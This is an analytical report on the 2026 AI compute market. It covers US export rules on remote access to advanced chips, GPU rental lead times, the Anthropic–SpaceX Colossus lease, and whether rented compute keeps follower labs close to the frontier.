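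Congress was the first to try to close the gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would give BIS explicit power to regulate cloud access to chips and leave the detailed rules to the agency. It was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. By December 1, members of Congress were pressing for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

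BIS acted without the new law. Its rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad that gives companies from the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for these chips is the peak speed in teraFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

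H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is about 758 chips

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so the limit is about 333 chips

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750. Both figures are correct because they refer to different chips. ByteDance's planned cluster was more than 100 times the limit.

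The limit covers all the restricted customers at one site together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS combines sites that operate as a single pool, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. BIS also counts a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company. An exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide that information, BIS presumes the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

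A Chinese developer can still rent a useful amount of computing power. At 30 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would take about seven months to perform the 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2. Training at the scale of Grok 4 would take the same GPUs many decades.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a licence even if it imported the chips lawfully, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre already renting above the limit has 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS now also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

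BIS went further and reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it says the rule always meant this. If ByteDance was the main user of Aolani's servers, the exports behind them may have needed a licence all along, despite Nvidia's assurance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, since BIS had supported the bill that would grant that authority.

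BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, which in practice usually blocks the company from buying controlled American technology. On November 23, BIS listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and Apex, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips. Company records that Reuters obtained list $13.3 billion of Megaspeed's deals but don't identify who used the computing power or show that any chips went to China, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*.

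### Waits by type of customer

Indian companies, which face no such ban, were waiting three to six months for GPUs in November 2026, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026). Juspay, a payments company, could pay from its own cash flow but still had only a promise of delivery within that time. Rahul Agarwalla, an investor, said that three-year commitments were the better way to get capacity, but that startups struggle to forecast what they will need. Some of the companies Rediff interviewed were ordering cards to own, so the waiting times cover buying as well as renting.

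The waits for the main types of renter in 2026 were roughly these:

| Customer | What it needs to get GPUs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer renewing a contract | The provider's new rate and length | None |
| Frontier lab renting a whole site | Billions of dollars over several years | About a month for a finished site; a year or more for one not yet built |
| One of a cloud's biggest customers | Its existing spending | Ahead of smaller customers; no figure published |
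| Funded startup wanting hundreds of GPUs | One to three years' commitment, up to 30 percent upfront, perhaps a guarantor | Two to five months in spring |
| Small team wanting a cluster for a few weeks | A free short booking, or an investor's cluster | Minutes to weeks if there is an opening; otherwise no date |
| Anyone wanting one server by the hour | A free machine | Minutes, or no date |
| Chinese company renting abroad above the limit | A US licence for the data centre, since November 19 | Until BIS decides |

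## Why renting kept compute lead times short, and at what scale it stops

In 2026 a renter might wait minutes for one server and more than a year for a large new site. Epoch AI described this pattern in 2025, as part of an argument that growth in AI computing would soon slow. Because investors can't know in advance what a much larger model will earn, Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps ten times more compute, see how the resulting model sells, and then decide whether to pay for the next step. Longer steps delay these decisions and slow the growth of compute.

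The lead time depends on what somebody has to build first:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time | Epoch AI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero | Google reservations at 6 hours' to 3 days' notice |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year | Six months for Meta to add 10,000 A100s to a cluster |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | xAI's Colossus, unusually fast at 122 days |
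| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Two years for Crusoe to expand a campus in Abilene to 1.2 gigawatts |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 12–18 months for delivery of the equipment alone |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About three years to build TSMC's Arizona plant, before permits |

Individual projects can fall well outside these ranges. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will have taken four to five years if it opens in late 2029 or 2030 as planned.

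Epoch AI sums up the table as roughly one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. From the middle of the buying range, about $170 million, to a new chip factory at $300 billion, lead time rises by four years, or about 1.2 years for each tenfold increase in spending. The step from buying GPUs to building a data centre works out at about 0.8 years per tenfold increase. Later in the same article, Epoch AI writes as if its estimate were eight months and allows that the true figure could be four. The evidence that lead times grow with compute is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

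On this reasoning, Epoch AI moved its projection for a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The slowdown hadn't arrived by 2026. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI assumes that investors see the returns from one step before paying for the next, but the largest labs haven't worked that way. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the company had made about $895 billion of commitments by the autumn, when its revenue was about $17 billion a quarter. A company that orders several steps ahead can keep growing while each step takes longer, as long as its forecasts are accurate.

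Renting stops being quick when nobody has enough GPUs free, and the $30 million limit is a rough guide to where that happened in 2025. The limit doesn't come from the price. At the March 2026 contract rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour, $30 million rents about 5,900 H100s for 90 days, while the same money buys about 840 in servers at $285,000 each.

### Why renting was fast

Renting takes almost no time if the provider has already done the slow work, which means ordering the chips, finding a building, connecting the power and testing the network:

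customer's wait = time needed to build − provider's head start

A customer doesn't have to wait for a cluster if the provider started building it early enough. For example, a provider that began a one-year project 14 months ago can hand over the cluster today.

A provider can risk starting early because it only has to expect enough customers, without knowing who they will be. Pooling demand makes that a reasonable bet. Suppose 100 research teams each need 100 GPUs for a fifth of the time, at unrelated times. If every team bought its own, they would own 10,000 GPUs and leave 80 percent idle on average. A provider with 3,000 GPUs could meet all the demand more than 99 percent of the time, because more than 30 teams would rarely need GPUs at once.

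This only works if each customer is small. Suppose a single large developer replaces 20 of the teams and needs 2,000 GPUs for a fifth of the time. Average demand stays the same, but during the large developer's runs the provider has too few GPUs about 94 percent of the time, because the other 80 teams usually need more than the 1,000 GPUs left. Over the year, the provider falls short about 19 percent of the time instead of under 1 percent.

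Pooling also fails if everyone's demand rises together. If each of the original 100 teams needs its GPUs 40 percent of the time instead of 20, the same 3,000 GPUs are too few more than 97 percent of the time. Doubling demand means that teams who could almost always rent immediately almost never can. Real demand is less regular, but the example helps explain how hundreds of GPUs could be available within days in 2025 and sold out a few months later. The spread of AI agents raised many customers' demand during those months.

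### When frontier runs outgrew short-term rental

For most of the 2010s, a leading training run used a small fraction of a cloud company's GPUs. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs in 2012, when an Amazon customer could already rent 16 without requesting a higher limit. By the 2020s, according to Epoch AI, frontier developers needed tens of thousands.

Frontier training runs probably outgrew what a customer can now reserve on published terms around 2020 or 2021. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a frontier run would have needed about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2021, or 5,800 A100s for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, and about 1,200 A100s in 2020. A customer can reserve 1,200 A100s on published terms today, but 5,800 is well beyond what Amazon lets an organisation book in Capacity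 Blocks. Individual models didn't follow the trend exactly, so the date could be off by a year either way.

Epoch AI's cases come from after the crossover. OpenAI rented the 25,000 A100s for GPT-4, but from an investor that built capacity for it, which is very different from booking a cluster on a website.

xAI's experience is more telling. The company tried to work with Oracle's cloud to train Grok 3, then decided to get the GPUs itself because that would be faster. It finished Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. That is shorter than the half-year Epoch AI allows for buying GPUs without building anything. For xAI in 2024, the usual order was reversed, and building beat renting. Oracle would presumably have had to build a cluster that large too, so renting it would have saved little construction time. Competition made renting harder as well. OpenAI took capacity in 2024 that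 had originally been meant for Elon Musk, xAI's founder, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

Developers a little behind the frontier could keep renting for several more years. In 2025, a thousand or so GPUs for two months were still enough for a run about the size of DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's lead time of "about zero" applies to this case. Its statement that cloud compute had been enough for training "close to the frontier" since 2010 is fair for these developers, but not for the largest runs after about 2021.

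### From building project to lease

xAI built Colossus because renting was too slow. Two years later, Anthropic needed GPUs sooner than it could build its own site, so it rented Colossus from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios, leaving it with too few GPUs to serve its users.

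Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, visited Musk in late March to negotiate, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The companies announced the deal on May 6. It covered all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power, and Anthropic expected to be using them within the month. The lead time was about two months from Brown's visit. That many GPUs would cost about $7.8 billion at the price of an H100 server, and Epoch AI's table gives a lead time of one to three years for an investment of that size.

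The reported price of $1.25 billion a month covered more than Colossus 1. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites SpaceX's June 12 prospectus, which describes about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. At that scale, the price works out to about $5.27 per GPU-hour, more than double the March price of a one-year H100 contract, although some of the GPUs are faster than an H100. Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

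Reports differ on how long the lease lasts, partly because the companies changed it:

| Date in 2026 | Where the terms appeared | Length | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's first public filing | Through May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| May 28 | Musk's post on X | 180 days | 90 days' notice |
| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | Through May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
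| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the first set of terms, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage from the filing. Musk seemed to contradict those terms when he wrote that SpaceX had not committed to a multi-year lease of Colossus, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*.

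The June prospectus largely explains the difference. Neither side could give notice for three months, and the notice period was then 90 days, so the three-year contract bound each side for only about 180 days. The filings are better evidence than the post because the companies are responsible under securities law for what they disclose in them.

Under the October terms, the first agreement can't end before early April 2027, and the second can't end before the end of May 2027. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which it expects in December 2026.

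SpaceX can give notice too. Its lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, given the shortage, the company could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Anthropic got the GPUs quickly, but once the fixed period ends it could lose them faster than it could replace them, because a new data centre takes much longer than 90 days to build.

### Was it only one idle site?

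Press reports give different reasons why Colossus 1 was available. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that the site had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, ever needed. The Information reported that xAI was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, though according to Axios it is unclear how much of this came from weak demand and how much from low utilisation. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. By May, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

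SpaceX's prospectus described renting GPUs to Anthropic as a way to earn money from unused computing capacity, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. The deal pooled capacity between two large developers. xAI had built for demand that didn't come, while Anthropic's demand was outrunning its supply. Neither company had planned this, and two labs whose needs rise at the same time couldn't share capacity this way.

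Renting is not fast at every scale. Anthropic could not simply go elsewhere for capacity, and Meta turned it down. Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is the normal lead time for a frontier lab that rents, and it is within the one to two years that Epoch AI gives for building a data centre. Some of the capacity Anthropic had ordered by late 2026 would arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

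Spending figures also suggest that nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 came from one supplier, SpaceX. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute that quarter, equal to about half of its compute and infrastructure expense, and said it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year commitments. SpaceX received about $5.03 billion in the same quarter from its largest customer, which it calls Customer B. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compares the two figures but doesn't treat the match as proof that they are the same money.

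Reflection AI, an AI developer, also agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GPUs through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). At Anthropic's price per GPU, that would rent about 39,000 GPUs, so SpaceX still had tens of thousands to offer or expected to have them soon.

Beyond that, SpaceX's tenants depend on construction. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and was aiming for 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. In November, Musk said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic hasn't announced such an order, which would be more than four times the 2.2 gigawatts SpaceX was aiming to have by the end of October. No provider can fill an order several times its total capacity without building more. Musk said power, cooling and electrical equipment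 were holding up new sites.

The lease therefore shows that renting can be fast up to the largest block of GPUs that somebody has idle, a limit that changes over time. In April 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked couldn't supply 64 GPUs on demand, but a month later Anthropic moved into a site with 220,000.

### How much of the world's compute two labs use

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which calls its figures for individual labs more tentative than its usual work.

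The estimate for OpenAI is the firmer of the two. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs of Nvidia's chips and a guess at which chip generations OpenAI had. As a check, it compared the result with reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute during the year. For a fleet that grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, that is roughly $1.75 to $2 an hour for each, close to contract prices at the time.

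Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had a million or more H100-equivalents in total. It based this on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and on Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips.

The world total is less certain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation lagged sales by three months, about 16 million were running and the two labs had around 17 percent of them. If it lagged by six months, 12 million were running and the labs had about 23 percent, a little above Epoch AI's range.

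OpenAI and Anthropic had a larger share of the compute that anyone could rent than of the total. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and xAI used 600,000 to 700,000. Google had about 4 million running and used roughly half of its machine-learning compute for its own products and research. Without Meta's and xAI's compute and the half that Google used itself, about 11 million of the 16 million remain, and OpenAI and Anthropic had about a quarter of that. Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their GPUs themselves, which would raise the share further.

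The two labs could cause a shortage with only a quarter of the rental market because other customers were already using most of the rest, leaving little idle capacity to rent. The labs' growth matters more than their share. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If the two labs had 20 percent of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and roughly 80 percent after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to continue that long, because the whole industry would have to build much faster to keep up. It named the two labs as the most likely cause of the tight supply in early 2026 and of a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices.

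### Why the wait grows as spare capacity shrinks

Once a provider has no idle GPUs, a new customer has to wait for other customers' contracts to end or for a new site to open. Leaving new sites aside, the wait for whoever is first in line is roughly:

wait ≈ (GPUs wanted − GPUs idle) ÷ GPUs coming free per day

The number coming free per day is the provider's stock, divided by the average contract length in days, multiplied by the share of customers who don't renew. Take a provider with 10,000 GPUs and a customer who wants 1,000 of them:

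| Idle GPUs | Average contract | Customers who renew | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Any length | Any share | None |
| 200 | 3 months | None | 7 days |
| None | 1 year | None | 5 weeks |
| None | 2 years | None | 10 weeks |
| None | 2 years | Half | 21 weeks |

The customer sees no change while the provider's idle stock falls from 5,000 GPUs to 1,000. Below 1,000, the customer suddenly has to wait, and longer contracts and renewals make the wait longer. If another customer who also wants 1,000 GPUs is ahead in the queue, the wait in the last row doubles to about ten months.

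The 21-week wait in this example is about what new customers faced in April 2026, but the example is simplified. Real contracts end in bunches, and the GPUs that come free may be in several buildings, where they can't form one cluster. A customer who needs 1,000 GPUs may have to wait for a single tenant of that size to leave, whereas one who needs 16 can use almost any group that comes free.

In 2026, early renewals, hoarding and longer contracts made the shortage worse by reducing the number of GPUs that came free each day. Large labs have the strongest reason to keep the GPUs they rent, since they may wait more than a year for their next cluster.

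Providers can also withdraw capacity for their own use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic while developing or selling AI of their own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". A provider's unused GPUs count as spare only if it is willing to rent them to a competitor, as SpaceX was and Meta was not.

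### Does renting only move the wait to the provider?

For the world as a whole, renting mostly just changes who bears the lead time, because somebody still has to order the chips and build the data centre. Renting doesn't get chip factories or power plants built any sooner, and total compute can't grow faster than manufacturers and builders supply it.

A customer waits less when the provider builds before the customer has decided to train anything, because construction happens while the customer has no use for GPUs. The provider takes on the risk that demand won't arrive, as happened to xAI at Colossus 1, and the customer pays for that risk in the hourly price.

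Renting also reduces the number of GPUs that must be made, housed and powered. In the pooling example, 3,000 shared GPUs did almost the same job as 10,000 separate ones. The next customer can use a cluster as soon as the last one leaves. Specialist providers get faster with practice. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into a working service in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

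Renting saves less time as the order grows, because providers don't build sites for hundreds of thousands of GPUs until they have signed a tenant. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The provider has no head start in such a deal, so the tenant waits about as long as it would if it built the site itself.

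A large renter may also wait for things it can't control. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments either could be cancelled or depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing, premises or permits. One $34.9 billion deal with Lambda can end if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its building in time. Anthropic expected to pay only about 2 percent of the $214 billion before October 2027.

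Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He rents out GPUs in competition with those companies, so he has a reason to describe them as weak. But lenders already prefer sites with long-term tenants, and if they stop financing other sites, small customers will lose the capacity built in advance that made renting quick.

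Anthropic is trying to shorten its own wait by having partners secure land, power and buildings early, while it delays committing to chips until it knows better what it needs. It began signing contracts for this programme, Anthropic Direct, around the end of September 2026, and the partners will also run the data centres. If the building and power are ready in time, the remaining wait should be closer to the half-year that Epoch AI allows for buying GPUs than to the two or three years it allows for a very large site. Anthropic says it will use this capacity to replace the expensive short-term compute it rents when demand exceeds its plans.

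## Whether rented compute keeps rival labs close

Quick GPU rental could plausibly shorten the capability gap, the number of months by which a developer's best model trails its rivals', because a developer that falls behind can rent a cluster without first building one. It still has to use that cluster to produce a model as good as its rivals'.

The main measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. These groups match followers and leaders reasonably well but match renters and owners poorly, because several companies on both sides rent most of their compute.

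### How many months behind

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on its capabilities index, Epoch measured how long after a closed model an open model reached it. An open model counted as matching a closed one if the difference in their scores wasn't statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, about 14 months later.

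In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This time it took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

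Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the other two. In this one, two models counted as level only if they were within one point of each other. That stricter test probably explains some of the difference.

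Government testers have also compared models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open model it tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one on hacking and one on reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

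| Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several fields (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general index (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and the frontier, hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
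| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the frontier, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

About half a year is a fairer summary of the gap between open and closed models than four months. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

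Two rankings from autumn 2026 differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind on the LiveBench test, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, on an index from Artificial Analysis. That index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. It is hard to convert either gap into a number of months.

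### How rental could narrow the gap

Suppose a follower starts work only when it sees a rival's new model, and training takes three months. It can finish in three months if it rents GPUs immediately, or in about nine if it has to buy them, since buying takes about half a year. Most of the measured gaps are shorter than nine months, so in most cases followers can't have waited for the release and then ordered chips. They could have rented GPUs, but they could also have used clusters they already owned.

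Renting also helps developers with limited budgets. At March 2026 prices, a developer that needs H100s for a single 90-day run can rent about seven times as many as it could buy for the same money.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a model for working out what this does to the gap:

performance = f(g(spending))

Here g converts dollars into FLOP, and f converts FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve g and better methods improve f, so the same spending produces a better model each year. The cost of reaching any given performance therefore falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But every developer, including the leader, also gets better performance from the same budget, which is the performance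 effect.

Suppose a dollar of training goes eight times as far each year. That is roughly the sixfold annual gain from better methods multiplied by the 40 percent gain from cheaper computing. Three developers each spend the same amount every year, and some capability takes as much training as $200 million buys today. The table gives the value of each developer's training run at today's efficiency:

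| Developer | Yearly spending | Today | After one year | After two years | Reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $200 million | $200 million | $1.6 billion | $12.8 billion | Today |
| Follower | $20 million | $20 million | $160 million | $1.3 billion | After 13 months |
| University | $2 million | $2 million | $16 million | $128 million | After 27 months |

The follower gets the capability after 13 months, but by then the leader's run is worth $2 billion at today's efficiency. The follower is always 13 months behind:

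months behind = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain)

If the leader triples its spending and the follower doesn't, the gap grows to about 20 months. Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to widen in practice, because the largest investors have raised their spending fastest. The gap closes if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in reading handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and the leaders had almost no room to improve.

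By this formula, getting seven times as much compute from the same budget would bring a follower about 11 months closer to the leader if the leader gained nothing from renting. If both benefited equally, the ratio between them would stay the same, and so would the gap. Rental helped small developers more in 2025, when they could book a cluster for a few weeks while frontier labs needed sites built for them, than in 2026, when providers favoured their biggest customers.

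Whether the leading labs rent or own their compute seems to make little difference to their ranking. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the best scores were 159 for OpenAI, 157 for Google, 156 for Anthropic and 155 for Meta, a spread equal to less than four months of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google and Meta mostly use their own. Meta had more computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but still scored lowest of the four. However, OpenAI and Anthropic rent on contracts worth billions of dollars, so their results provide little evidence of what short-term rental can do for a smaller rival.

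### Published methods, moving staff and distillation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Under the assumptions above, a tenfold disadvantage should put a developer 13 months behind. The measured gaps are about half that, so followers must be either getting more out of each dollar than the leaders or saving work by learning from them.

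Rival labs can stay close by copying methods. Within seven months of the announcement of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, before DeepMind published the details. It came fairly close, scoring 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. The team trained it on 64 V100s for four weeks, or about 43,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost roughly $130,000 at Amazon's original on-demand price. Compute was easy to get, and the team presumably spent most of the seven months working out the method.

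Companies copy each other's advances. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and some used several times less compute. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. But knowledge moves towards the leaders too, since they can read open papers and hire from smaller labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Leaders also publish less now. Pilz and colleagues point out that in 2019 OpenAI described how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's design.

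Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a method loosely called distillation. This helps followers more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Much smaller models can learn a lot this way, but they lose more as they shrink. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, using about 4 billion tokens. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

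Epoch AI thinks distillation might cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar ability several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute "probably can't fully make up" the difference by any of these routes. A follower still needs months for its own training run, and it must do its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well in many settings. Leaders can also keep their best models private.

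That conclusion fits the measured gaps. If copying and distillation together give a follower a threefold saving, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold, and the formula gives a gap of seven months. A fivefold saving gives four months. The arithmetic is crude, and both savings are guesses based on Epoch AI's "several", but it can reproduce the gaps without any special benefit from renting.

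Models trained with similar amounts of compute also differ a lot. These scores and estimates come from Epoch AI:

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
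| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Each of these runs would take about 1,700 to 2,100 H100s for 90 days, a size that neoclouds advertise. Meta and Alibaba released their models in the same month, and Alibaba's scored nine or ten points higher, equal to about eight months of frontier progress. A developer with enough money to rent 2,000 GPUs could have gotten either result. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's strong results to the company's great skill at building models and its work on the GLM series since 2021.

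Rental still matters when followers copy the leader. A follower that needs a fifth as much compute has to get that fifth somewhere, and the saving can make the run small enough to rent. The effects of copying and rental multiply, so it is hard to say how much of the closeness between labs each one explains.

### What would tell the explanations apart

If rented compute keeps rival labs close to the leaders, the gap should widen when GPUs become hard to rent. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag rose from three months to four just as the rental market tightened, but this is weak evidence because the earlier estimate's confidence interval already included four months. Epoch AI also changed its method, and using the stricter version of the new method adds two months to the estimate, more than the whole increase.

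The second estimate covers only five months, so it depends on a handful of release dates. Under its method, the gap grows by a day for every day without a better open model, then drops when one comes out. The estimate is also too early to show much effect from the spring shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the four-month gap alongside an estimate that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. But models released early in 2026 were mostly trained on GPUs that their developers secured in 2025, so the shortage would affect models released from the summer onward.

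The results since then don't clearly favour either explanation. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June, which was narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October, but it used different tests. The shortage also affected the leading labs, and followers with existing contracts could keep their GPUs.

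The US restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, in force since November 19, should be a better test because they affect labs that are behind, not the leaders. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, so the restrictions are a bigger obstacle than chip supply for a Chinese company that can't rent there.

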